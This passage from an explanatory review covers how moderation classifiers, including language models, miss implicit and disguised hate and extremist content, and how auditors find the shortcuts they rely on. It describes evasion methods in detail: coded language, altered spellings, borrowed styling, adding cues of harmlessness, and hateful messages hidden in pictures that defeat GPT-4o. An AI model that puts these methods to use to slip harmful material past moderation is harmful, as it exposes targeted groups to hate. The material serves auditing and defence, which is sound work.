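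### Hostility without slurs

Implicit hate speech attacks a group without slurs or openly abusive language, for example through stereotypes, sarcasm or metaphor. Some people write this way out of habit, and others to get past a filter. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that recognising it can require knowledge from outside the post, but researchers have mostly tested classifiers on posts without context.

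One common test set is Latent Hatred, which *When to Invoke* (2026) describes as 22,056 tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. It includes 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, each with a written statement of what the tweet implies. Another test set, ToxiGen, contains about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. One statement claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but contains no slur and names no group.

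Prompted language models can miss a large share of implicit hate. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting methods caught 42–59% of implicitly hateful posts, while a system of several cooperating agents caught 75%. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless posts, was 86%, so it correctly passed about 97% of the harmless ones. Its remaining mistakes included posts that relied on stereotypes and required broader social and political knowledge to understand.

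Recent models do much better on simpler material. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences, and found a balanced accuracy of 95.3–96.6%. But among hateful sentences that were identical except for the group named, three of the models missed more of those about women. The miss rate was higher by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you," for example.

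Here, a group's name seems to make a model less likely to flag a sentence, the opposite of the effect Dixon and colleagues studied. Swapping the group may also change the meaning slightly, because a reader could take that sentence as a complaint about one person. Even so, high average accuracy hid a difference that would matter to the people the posts attack.

High recall can also come with many false positives. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's judgements with human labels on text written by older language models. GPT-5-mini caught 91.8% of the hateful texts but flagged 748 harmless ones, or about 18%. The figures combine explicit and implicit hate, so high recall doesn't show that GPT-5-mini can recognise the implicit kind.

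*AHA-Memes* (2026) provides more direct evidence on implicit hate by testing models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on a collection of Arabic memes. When the models had no examples or extra training for the task, their main failing was low recall. In the missed hateful memes that the researchers examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had read the text and interpreted the images correctly but had difficulty classifying the implied message as hateful or not.

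Understanding a hateful message but still passing it is a different problem from relying on vocabulary. Earlier research cited in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o frequently misinterpreted hateful metaphors. If newer models understand hateful messages but still pass them, a clearer policy on what counts as hateful may help more than better language understanding. The studies differ too much in language, data and prompts to show how far models have improved, and *AHA-Memes* examined only one model's misses for this problem. The best model may also depend on the test. When *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* compared models including Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 on implicit hate, different models did best on different datasets.

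## How does disguised extremist content exploit these weaknesses?

A classifier trained on past posts works well only while new harmful posts share the cues of the old ones. People who want to get harmful material past it can leave out cues that were associated with harm in the training data, or add cues that were associated with harmlessness. Their intended audience still understands the message because its meaning never depended on those cues.

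In the two-feature example, where a keyword outweighed a rough reading of the content, removing the keyword from every harmful post cut recall from 95% to zero. Adding harmless cues can also get a harmful post past a classifier, even one that picks up some of the meaning. Suppose a video's content alone points to an 80% probability of harm, or odds of 4 to 1, and its style was eight times as common among harmless training videos as among harmful ones. A classifier that treats content and style as independent evidence divides the odds by eight, which gives 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. With a threshold of 50%, the video passes. The calculation was right for the training data, where few harmful videos had that style, but people who post harmful videos can choose to adopt it.

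Extremists disguise content in several ways. Coded language has a harmful meaning that insiders recognise but that doesn't follow from the literal one. Indirect phrasing implies a message without stating it. Altered form changes a word, sound or picture so that people can still recognise it but software may not. Borrowed styling makes a message look like ordinary entertainment. The first three mostly remove cues of harm, while borrowed styling adds cues of harmlessness. Altered copies can also defeat systems that match fingerprints of known files without judging their content.

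People can exploit a classifier without knowing how it works, because they can see which posts disappear and imitate the ones that stay up. Disguised posts can also become the majority without anyone adapting. If a platform starts with 100 open and 100 disguised posts and removes 90 open posts and 10 disguised ones, the disguised share rises from 50% to 90%. A high proportion of disguised posts is therefore weak evidence that people changed their behaviour to avoid moderation.

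Developers can retrain the classifier on the new posts, but styles keep changing. ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) reports that the look of online communities around jihadist groups has changed dramatically in about five years, and attributes this to younger supporters, new platforms, artificial intelligence and stronger recommendation algorithms.

### Pro-jihadist videos on TikTok

In *The TikTok Caliphate*, Karo, Divon and Hallinan studied how supporters of ISIS and al-Qaeda avoid moderation on TikTok. They used an anonymous account to search in English and Arabic for terms and symbols linked to these groups, and liked relevant videos, which prompted TikTok to recommend more. Between January and July 2024 they bookmarked more than 300 videos, which they used to describe five techniques. These fall under altered form, coded language and borrowed styling, and many videos combined several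 techniques.

The study shows that such videos were on the platform and what they looked like, but it can't show how common they were, because the researchers looked for them deliberately and let an algorithm extend the search. They also kept only videos with an explicit message of support and left out ambivalent ones, so the sample probably lacks the most heavily disguised material.

The study also doesn't show that the disguises worked. The researchers had no access to TikTok's classifier scores and no comparison group of similar videos without a disguise. If undisguised videos stayed up just as long, the volume of uploads might explain the misses better than the disguises do. Karo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how common or successful the techniques are.

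When they checked their bookmarks in October 2025, only 25 videos remained. TikTok may have removed many of the others after a delay, and some users may have taken down their own videos or changed accounts. The delay still matters, because some of the videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. But the same video can count as a miss in July and a detection in September, so recall on a live platform needs a time limit, such as the share of harmful videos removed within a day.

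TikTok's search function usually blocked the groups' names but let some altered forms through. One would expect this from a filter that relies on surface cues by comparing strings of characters. However, the search filter may have had little in common with the system that screened the videos.

### Implicit content on Dutch accounts

Deciding which content is disguised can itself be hard, as a study of posts about events in the Netherlands illustrates. In *Blurred Boundaries*, written for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues (2025) collected 320 posts from nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit to test whether a set of written criteria could reliably identify "implicit extremist content", meaning harmful extremist content whose meaning is concealed.

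They searched for keywords about two events, the November 2024 riots in Amsterdam and the projection of racist slogans onto a Rotterdam bridge at New Year 2023, and chose the accounts with the most problematic material. They left out YouTube and Facebook partly because those platforms removed or hid so much that borderline posts seemed less likely to remain. The results therefore describe what was left on a few selected accounts and are weak evidence about the platforms as a whole.

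None of the posts qualified as terrorist content. Thirteen were openly illegal under the study's criteria, as hate speech, incitement to violence or both. The number of implicit posts depended on how many warning signs the researchers required:

| Rule for counting a post as implicit extremist content | Posts | Share of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 195 | 61% |
| At least two signs | 122 | 38% |
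| Presumed intent to cause harm, plus another sign | 91 | 28% |
| Concealed meaning, plus another sign | 61 | 19% |

The researchers reject the loosest rule because humour counts as a sign of concealment, even though a joke may conceal nothing. Their main results match the third rule, under which 68% of the posts are neither implicit nor illegal. A developer training a classifier on these posts would first have to pick a rule, and the choice could triple the number of positive examples.

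One researcher originally coded all the posts, and colleagues recoded 34 of them. Nineteen changed category, with eleven moving from lawful to implicit, four from implicit to lawful, and four between implicit and openly illegal. This overstates the usual disagreement, since the team had picked 26 of the 34 because they were hard to judge. Most of the other eight, which were picked at random, matched. Some of the mismatches arose because the second coder saw only a single post, without the rest of the account. Many classifiers also see only a single post.

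Only seven posts contained altered text or spelling, and its purpose was to avoid platform limits on controversial words, not to hide an extremist message. But the search terms left out deliberate misspellings, so the sample was less likely to include accounts that relied on them. Coded symbols and slogans were also rare. Many posts used reasonable-sounding arguments for extremist ends, and others stated extremist views openly. The Dutch far-right accounts seldom used codes known from the English-speaking far right, so a list of codes compiled from English posts would have been little help.

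Under the third rule, 34% of posts from far-right accounts were implicit extremist content, compared with 12% of those from Islamist accounts. Van Ginkel and colleagues suggest that moderation may be better trained to find Islamist material, or that the two groups behave differently online. The data are weak evidence for either explanation, because the 12% is only four posts out of 34. Differences between platforms are equally uncertain. Nearly half of the TikTok posts were implicit, but they came from only three accounts.

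### Finding coded language that nobody has listed

The simplest way to detect coded language is to keep a list of known terms or train a classifier on examples of them. Both approaches become less effective as users replace terms that outsiders have learned to recognise. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find new terms, and *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these methods.

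Some methods look for ordinary words in unusual contexts. A program represents each word by a list of numbers derived from the words that often appear near it. If an innocent word starts appearing in the same contexts as known harmful terms, its numbers become more similar to theirs, and a person can check whether it has acquired a second meaning. A related approach compares a word's use in two collections of text. Most of these methods need some known terms to start from and search only within a chosen subject or community. Other methods train a model on a few labelled examples, then train it further on labels it produces itself, but early mistakes can then spread.

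Large language models can judge context without a list of codes, and Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether a description of how codes work would help the models. They built a taxonomy with 11 classes and 33 subclasses, switching between theory and real examples until they needed no new classes. It sorts coded expressions by how they conceal a meaning and how a reader recovers it, ignoring topic and motive. Some classes cover changes to a word's spelling or sound. Others cover hints and metaphors, new meanings for existing signs, pictures used as words, and switches between languages. A new code may therefore fit a known class even if no list contains it.

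The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two annotators decided whether each post contained coded language before they assigned any class, so the taxonomy didn't determine which posts counted as coded. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.85). Three language models then labelled the posts and marked the coded expressions, with and without the taxonomy in the prompt. Recall and precision in this table refer to individual coded expressions, not whole posts.

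| Model | Accuracy on whole posts, without → with | Recall, without → with | Precision, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 48.3% → 62.3% | 79.1% → 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 61.8% → 66.0% | 74.6% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% → 82.8% | 53.4% → 58.9% | 68.3% → 71.3% |

The taxonomy raised recall for all three models but lowered precision for two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only one percentage point in accuracy. Even with the taxonomy, every model missed at least a third of the expressions.

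Older methods did worse. Two conventional classifiers trained on labelled posts reached about 68% accuracy in a shifted test. For this test, all posts that shared a source keyword went into either the training data or the test data, so the classifiers could not score well by recognising a familiar term. Two methods that learned without labels scored 52% and 59%, while answering "not coded" every time would have scored 55%.

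An incomplete taxonomy can be worse than none. GPT-5.4 was less accurate with two of the four older taxonomies tested than with no taxonomy, perhaps because a partial list directs attention away from whatever it omits. Dropping any one class from the new taxonomy also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points. But the new taxonomy is both broader and more finely divided than the older ones, so it is unclear from these comparisons which property matters more.

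The improvement also appeared on 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews that other researchers had labelled. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 58% to 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 81%. But neither dataset was about extremism. The posts covered sensitive subjects in general, and the test included no images, video or sound. Models may be worse at recognising a code that a small extremist group invented last month than one that thousands of TikTok users share.

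### People who use codes to protect themselves

Firoozfar and colleagues note that vulnerable and marginalised people use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects safely, sometimes because they expect a platform to hide posts that name those subjects directly. The ways of encoding a meaning are the same whoever uses them, so coded language isn't evidence of harm by itself.

Suppose that 20,000 of a million posts contain coded language and 200 of those are extremist. A detector that found 60% of coded posts, whatever their purpose, would flag 12,000 of them, of which only 120 would be extremist. A platform that removed every flagged post would take down 99 other coded posts for each extremist one, plus any uncoded posts flagged by mistake. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore propose their taxonomy for initial screening, with separate models or people to judge the target, the context and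 the likely harm.

Symbols pose the same problem. Some symbols in the TikTok videos also express ordinary Muslim belief, and took their extremist meaning from the surrounding words and pictures. Karo and colleagues describe how pro-Palestinian and digital rights advocates objected when Meta banned one political symbol as a stand-in for support for Hamas. The advocates said people used it to express resistance rather than to support terrorism. A rule that treats such a symbol as proof of extremism is itself a shortcut, because it replaces one surface cue with another.

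### Hateful messages hidden in pictures

*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang et al., 2025) tested moderation systems on pictures of harmless scenes arranged so that the whole scene forms a hateful word or symbol. The 1,571 pictures were based on 23 words and phrases and 39 images of symbols. Annotators from the research team noticed the message immediately in 1,031 of them, and in the other 540 only in versions that imitated a view from further away. The researchers made the pictures themselves, so the study measures detection, not how often people post such images.

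The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 16 of the 23 words (70%) and 33 of the 39 symbols (85%) when they were shown plainly. When they were hidden in pictures, the same classifier flagged 21% of the pictures with words and 25% of those with symbols. The percentages for plain messages are imprecise because the samples were so small.

The four commercial services in the test missed most of the images even when the word or symbol was not disguised. None flagged more than 22% of the plain words or 44% of the plain symbols, and none flagged more than 2% of either when hidden. The plain images showed a word or symbol with no context, which some services may not treat as a violation. One service had no separate category for hateful images, so the researchers used its general result for unsafe content.

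Multimodal language models recognised plain messages much more often than hidden ones. Averaged over three prompts, GPT-4o flagged all of the plain messages but only 2% of the hidden words and 3% of the hidden symbols, even though two of the prompts told the model to look for hidden patterns. No model exceeded about 10% on hidden content when asked for step-by-step analysis.

To find out whether the hateful meaning was the obstacle, Qu and colleagues also tested 260 pictures that each hid a single digit. The best model identified 9.5% of the digits. Nothing about a digit should cause a model to withhold or misjudge it, so most of these failures must come from how the models process the picture.

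Blurring the pictures to remove the scene's fine detail, then increasing their contrast, raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and the best classifier's from 21% to 82%, with no change to the models. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that many image networks depend more on local shape than on the overall outline. Qu and colleagues also found that CLIP, whose image encoder several of the tested systems use, grouped the pictures by their visible scene, largely regardless of the hidden message.

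Every picture in the blurring test was hateful, so the higher figures reflect better recall, but the test didn't measure how many harmless pictures the systems would flag after blurring. A classifier trained specially for the task reached 94% accuracy and 93% precision on a roughly even mix of hateful and harmless hidden images. This was an in-distribution test, with training and test pictures from the same collection, so the classifier might score lower on new messages or different kinds of scenes. The language models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2, are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

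### Why did the classifier miss it?

Three posts from the Dutch study show why a harmful post that stays online doesn't necessarily reveal a shortcut. One comment phrased a wish for violence against Muslims as a regret, and van Ginkel and colleagues suggest that this indirect phrasing may have caused the miss. Another insulted Arabs and wished for their deaths without any disguise, yet it stayed up. The third was a claim that Muslims had no place in the Netherlands. The researchers classed it as hate speech but accept that freedom of expression might protect it, in which case leaving it up was not a mistake.

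All three posts came from Reddit, where volunteers moderate many forums, so people may have seen the posts and decided to keep them. Platforms declined to take part in the study, and without their records outsiders can't tell whether a classifier gave a post a low score, gave it a high score that a moderator overruled, or never processed it.

An auditor with access to a classifier can test at least five explanations for a missed post, and more than one may apply.

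| Explanation | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Weak classifier | It also misses the same message in plain form |
| Perceptual limit | It fails on harmless content disguised in the same way, and improves when the content is easier to pick out |
| Unknown code | It labels the post correctly once someone supplies the meaning of the code |
| Shortcut | Its label changes when only an irrelevant cue changes |
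| Policy gap | It identifies the meaning correctly, but the rules don't clearly prohibit the post |

Testing the plain version of a message first shows whether a system would have missed it without the disguise. The commercial service that did best on plain hateful words missed 78% of them, and it missed 99.8% of the pictures that hid them. If it would also miss the hidden versions of the words it missed in plain form, hiding accounts for about a fifth of its misses on the pictures. The same calculation gives about three-fifths for the best classifier. GPT-4o missed no plain messages, so hiding accounts for all of its misses.

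For GPT-4o, the digits and the blurring test suggest a perceptual limit. This explanation overlaps with shortcut learning, because the image encoder may have learned to rely on fine detail that was usually enough in its training images. The two explanations still need different tests. If the hidden message never reaches the part of the model that makes the decision, rewriting the policy or supplying a list of codes won't help.

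In the taxonomy experiment, recall rose even though the prompt described ways of encoding a meaning rather than providing a dictionary of current codes. Some of the earlier misses therefore probably came from failing to check for a code, rather than from lacking the information to interpret it. A more direct test would give a model the meaning of each code in the posts it had missed and count how many labels changed.

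To show that a moderation system relies on a shortcut, an auditor needs counterfactual pairs, such as the same message with different styling, or the same styling with a harmless message. Neither field study tested such pairs. The best evidence that moderation systems follow irrelevant cues still comes from controlled experiments, such as the one in which guard models judged the same safe answer differently depending on whether the prompt was safe or unsafe. Disguised extremist posts probably exploit the same weakness, but the field studies don't measure how often.

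A gap in policy can look like a failure of understanding, as with the hateful Arabic memes that Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted correctly but still missed. ICCT argues that European Union rules and platforms' terms of service give guidance on openly illegal content but deal poorly with implicit extremist messages. Its codebook therefore separates interpretation from judgement. Coders first work out a post's concealed meaning, then assess the post against the legal criteria as if it had stated that meaning openly. An auditor can do the same with a missed post by giving several reviewers the decoded message and asking whether the rules prohibit it. If they disagree, the classifier's decision can't count as a clear false negative, because the post has no settled label.

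## How can you tell which cues a classifier relies on?

An auditor can find cues that correlate with a label by counting how often they appear together in the training data. The auditor then needs experiments to show that the classifier uses any of these cues, because a model may fail to learn a useful cue.

### Counting cues in the data

Suppose a training set has 1,000 posts, half of them harmful, and an auditor counts how many contain a certain word.

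| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Word present | 100 | 20 |
| Word absent | 400 | 480 |

Among posts with the word, the odds of harm are 100 to 20, or 5. Among posts without it, they are 400 to 480, or 0.83. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6. A ratio of 1 would mean no link between the word and the label.

If the developer collects ten times as many harmless posts of the same kind, the share of posts containing the word that are harmful falls from 83% to 33%, but the odds ratio stays at 6. This stability is useful because the proportion of harmful posts varies a lot between datasets. However, the odds ratio indicates little about how common a cue is. If the word appeared in only 10 harmful posts and 2 harmless ones, the ratio would still be about 5, but a classifier could gain almost nothing from learning it.

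### UNMASK, step by step

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates both checks for text classifiers. Its researchers tried it on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI's sentence pairs.

They first gave GPT-4o 5,000 of the pairs in small batches, without the labels, and had it propose recurring surface patterns. It had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One test checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

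The researchers then used 70% of the pairs to look for links between cues and labels, and the other 30% to confirm them. Checking 172 cues against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no cue were linked to any label. So they corrected for the number of tests and kept only links that held up in both parts of the data with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They chose ten of the remaining links by weighing the strength of the link, how common the cue was and how often it pointed to the right label.

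They then ran a quick screen on the classifiers. They took pairs where a cue pointed to the wrong label and checked whether the model chose that label more often than it did without the cue. Both models did so for all ten cues. This is weak evidence that the models rely on the cues, because pairs with and without a cue also differ in other ways, as do the photographs in SpurLens.

In the stronger test, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the cue while keeping the original label correct. A program reran the cue's code to confirm the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled each new pair without being shown the intended answer. The researchers then measured how far the classifier's probability for the cue's label fell. They counted a cue as used if the average fall was more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

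BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa used six. Six of the ten cues are listed below. The drops shown seem to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the cues that only BERT used.

| Cue | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs with the cue | Average fall | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 points | Both |
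| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 points | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 points | BERT |
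| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 points | Not shown for either |

A cue's odds ratio was a poor guide to whether the models relied on it. Of the ten cues, the one with the lowest ratio affected both models, but the researchers couldn't show that the one with the highest ratio affected either.

*UNMASK* suggests that neither model uses that last cue, but the evidence is weak. The average fall was larger than for two cues that counted as used, but the cue was so rare that the test had only 27 edited pairs, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size. An 80% chance would require about 80 pairs at the 5% significance level, or about 120 at the 1% level.

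### How far to trust the edits

Three of the ten cues are versions of word overlap, and six involve words such as "no", "never" or "always", so nine cues aren't nine separate shortcuts. Because one rewrite often removes several cues at once, the measured fall is an upper limit on what any single cue contributes.

The code that detects a cue can also be too literal. In one example, the original hypothesis was that Nepalese temples don't take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The rewritten version was that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". "Cannot" wasn't on the list of negation words, so the program recorded the negation as removed. A model that treats "cannot" as a sign of contradiction could still use the cue, and the test would underestimate its reliance on negation.

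Edits can also change the correct label. One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments. The label was still right in 94 of them, and the cue was gone in 98. Five of the 50 MNLI edits made the label wrong, all in borderline cases such as "never" softened to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits had reversed the label, that alone could have produced an average fall of up to 10 points. That probably didn't happen, because RoBERTa's output barely changed under the same edits for three of the cues that BERT used.

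On film reviews, the researchers found ten sentiment cues in each of two datasets, mostly words like "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty were common enough to test, and none counted as used, with average falls of under 1 point. *UNMASK* presents this as the expected result, since such words express what the label measures. That seems a little generous, because the test shows only that BERT didn't depend on those particular words. If a rewrite drops "terrible" but keeps the review negative, other words must express the sentiment. The result also comes from one model and one training run.

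The method also can't show whether a cue is irrelevant. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest fall (about 66 points). Both models clearly use insults, but insulting someone is part of what makes a comment toxic, so whether that is a shortcut depends on the platform's policy.

The biggest limitation of *UNMASK* is that every cue has to be written as a line of code. A classifier might flag posts because they are about immigration, or because they are written in the style of the forum that supplied most of the hateful examples. *UNMASK* would miss both, along with any other cue that depends on topic, style or meaning. It could also miss a cue that appears in one post in a thousand, because 5,000 posts would contain only about five examples. A full run on MNLI costs only about $10. Besides finding cues, *UNMASK* uses the confirmed ones to retrain the classifiers.

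### Contrast sets

A contrast set leaves the cues in place and changes the right answer. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small changes of this kind to examples from ten test sets. In one example, the model receives a pair of photographs and a sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing one word, "two" to "three", makes the sentence false.

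Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took roughly a week of work. In these 2020 experiments, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored about 94% on both. On some other tests, accuracy fell partly because the edited versions were harder. On one reading task, the model lost 15 points and people lost 7.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. Low consistency doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because getting two answers right is harder than getting one right. If mistakes on the original and edited film reviews were unrelated, consistency would be about 79% (93.8% × 84.2%), and the actual figure was 77.8%.

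A grammar test gave a very different result. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser, a program that works out sentence structure, was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited versions. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was 17.3%, compared with the 30% expected if its mistakes were unrelated. These figures imply that it got exactly one version right in 76% of the pairs, as it would if it usually picked the same attachment whatever came after "with". An auditor could also compare a hate speech classifier's consistency with the rate expected from unrelated mistakes.

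A failure on a contrast set shows that the model misses a distinction it should make, but not which cue it followed instead. A pass doesn't rule out such weaknesses, because experts can't try every possible change. Gardner and colleagues therefore describe contrast sets as having "negative predictive power", meaning that they can only reveal weaknesses.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a suite of this kind, *HateCheck*, for hate speech. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research and listed 59 abilities a classifier should have. They kept the 29 they could test with clear right answers, which excluded humour. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

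The researchers used templates with a slot for the group's name to produce the same number of sentences about each of seven groups. Five annotators judged every sentence, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones and others from the same templates, leaving 3,728. They then tested two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The results date from around the end of 2020, so they are not a guide to current systems.

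| Sentences | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Harmless: negated hate | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Harmless: quotes hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Harmless: neutral mention of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
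| Harmless: swearing | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Perspective usually did not flag neutral mentions of a group, and it could distinguish harmless swearing from hateful swearing, but it flagged nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement. This suggests it reacted to the hateful phrase and ignored the words that reversed it. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on the same test, but it also failed to flag 91% of the hateful sentences, so scores on harmless sentences are informative only alongside scores on their hateful counterparts.

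Overall accuracy on HateCheck is a poor measure of a classifier, because 69% of the sentences are hateful and answering "hateful" every time would beat both BERT models, which scored 63% and 60%. Accuracy by group is more informative. On sentences that differed only in the group named, the first BERT model got 35% right for women and 69–74% for the other six groups. The second did worst on sentences naming disabled people, with 37% right. The two models share an architecture, which suggests that their different weaknesses come from the training data.

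HateCheck is a fixed set of short, isolated English sentences, so it doesn't keep up with changes in language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them. HateCheck's sentences have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. High scores from recent models are evidence that they avoid the particular mistakes HateCheck tests for, but much weaker evidence that they can classify posts that depend on context or coded language.

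### Heat maps and the photographer's tag

A heat map scores each pixel or word in an input by its contribution to the model's decision. Heat maps are attractive mainly because an auditor can use them without having a particular cue in mind.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that works backwards through a model to give each pixel a score, with the scores adding up to the model's output. They applied it to two classifiers trained on a well-known set of 9,963 photographs, both of which did well on pictures of horses. For one, a neural network, a heat map of the scores highlighted the horse and rider. For the other, an older type of classifier, it highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag named the picture's source.

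About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. The heat map suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and editing the pictures confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the older classifier much less confident but barely affected the neural network. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

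The neural network also relied on a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding that developers add to the edges of pictures to make them square. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories, and found it only when they used a program to group similar heat maps across the whole dataset. They then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

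A person can look at a heat map and miss the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studies cases where the auditor doesn't know which cue to look for, and concludes that explanations such as heat maps may not reveal it. It also cites earlier work in which heat maps failed to reveal cues that people can't see in the picture.

Heat maps for text have a more basic problem, because different methods can give surprisingly different scores for the same model and input. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial shortcuts in training data so they knew which words should score highest. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that researchers had considered too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT. An auditor can similarly train a copy of the classifier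 with a planted cue and check whether the heat map highlights that cue before trusting the method on anything else.

### Data from a new source or period

The most realistic test uses posts from another platform, or posts written after the training data ends. It needs no theory about cues, so it can catch failures that nobody predicted, but it can't explain them. In the *UNMASK* experiments, a BERT model trained on long film reviews scored 92.1% on reviews from the same source, 91.4% on Yelp reviews and 79.0% on tweets. The experiments had not classed any of the tested sentiment cues as used by the model, so the 13-point drop on tweets had some other cause, perhaps an untested cue or the way people write tweets.

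A classifier can also lose accuracy on a new collection because that collection defines its labels differently. Röttger and colleagues trained one of their BERT models on a collection that labels offensive posts separately from hateful ones. If another collection counted some of those offensive posts as hateful, the model would lose accuracy there even if it had learned its original task perfectly. Relabelling a sample of the new posts under the old policy would show how much of the drop comes from the difference in labels.

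A good score on new data can also mislead, because the new data may contain the same cue as the training data. Two hate speech datasets might both consist of posts found by searching for slurs. A classifier that flags slurs would do well on both, but badly on a platform where people avoid slurs.

### An order for the audit

For a moderation classifier, it makes sense to start with broad checks that take little effort, and to edit inputs only once there is a specific cue to test.

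1. Write down what the classifier should respond to under the platform's policy, and which features shouldn't matter.
2. If the training data is available, count how often candidate cues appear with each label. Record how common each cue is as well as its odds ratio, and confirm the links on data that played no part in finding them.
3. Run the classifier on recent posts that reviewers have labelled under the current policy. Separate false positives from false negatives, and break both down by group, language and source.
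4. Use functional tests to narrow down the failures, reading each harmless test alongside its hateful counterpart. Add contrast sets made from the platform's own posts, since HateCheck's sentences are tidier than real ones.
5. If the failures still have no obvious cause and the auditor can see inside the model, use heat maps to look for suspects, after trying them on a planted cue.
6. Test each suspect with counterfactual pairs in both directions: remove the cue and keep the meaning, then keep the cue and change the meaning. Change one cue at a time where possible, and have people check the edits.

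Outside auditors often have only the classifier's answers, so they can't do the second and fifth steps, but they can still do the rest. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in a similar way. They compared results across target groups, then measured wrongly flagged and wrongly passed posts, and then looked for the reasons. The breakdown by group showed that the services often missed implicit hate against people with disabilities.

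In the last step, the auditor should count changed decisions as well as changes in the score. If the platform blocks posts that score above 0.8, an edit that lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves it blocked, while one that lowers it from 0.85 to 0.75 lets it through. The same cue can therefore be harmless at one threshold and serious at another, and the auditor should retest the pairs whenever the platform changes the threshold or retrains the classifier.

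## Which training methods reduce reliance on shortcuts?

When an audit shows that a classifier relies on a surface cue, developers can retrain it in three main ways. They can give more weight to examples that contradict the cue, add data in which the cue does not predict the label, or train a generative model that has to account for the whole input. Any of these can reduce accuracy on data like the original training set, because the cue helps predict the label there.

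### Giving more weight to rare groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so the loss on a rare group can stay high without affecting the average much. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2019 in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

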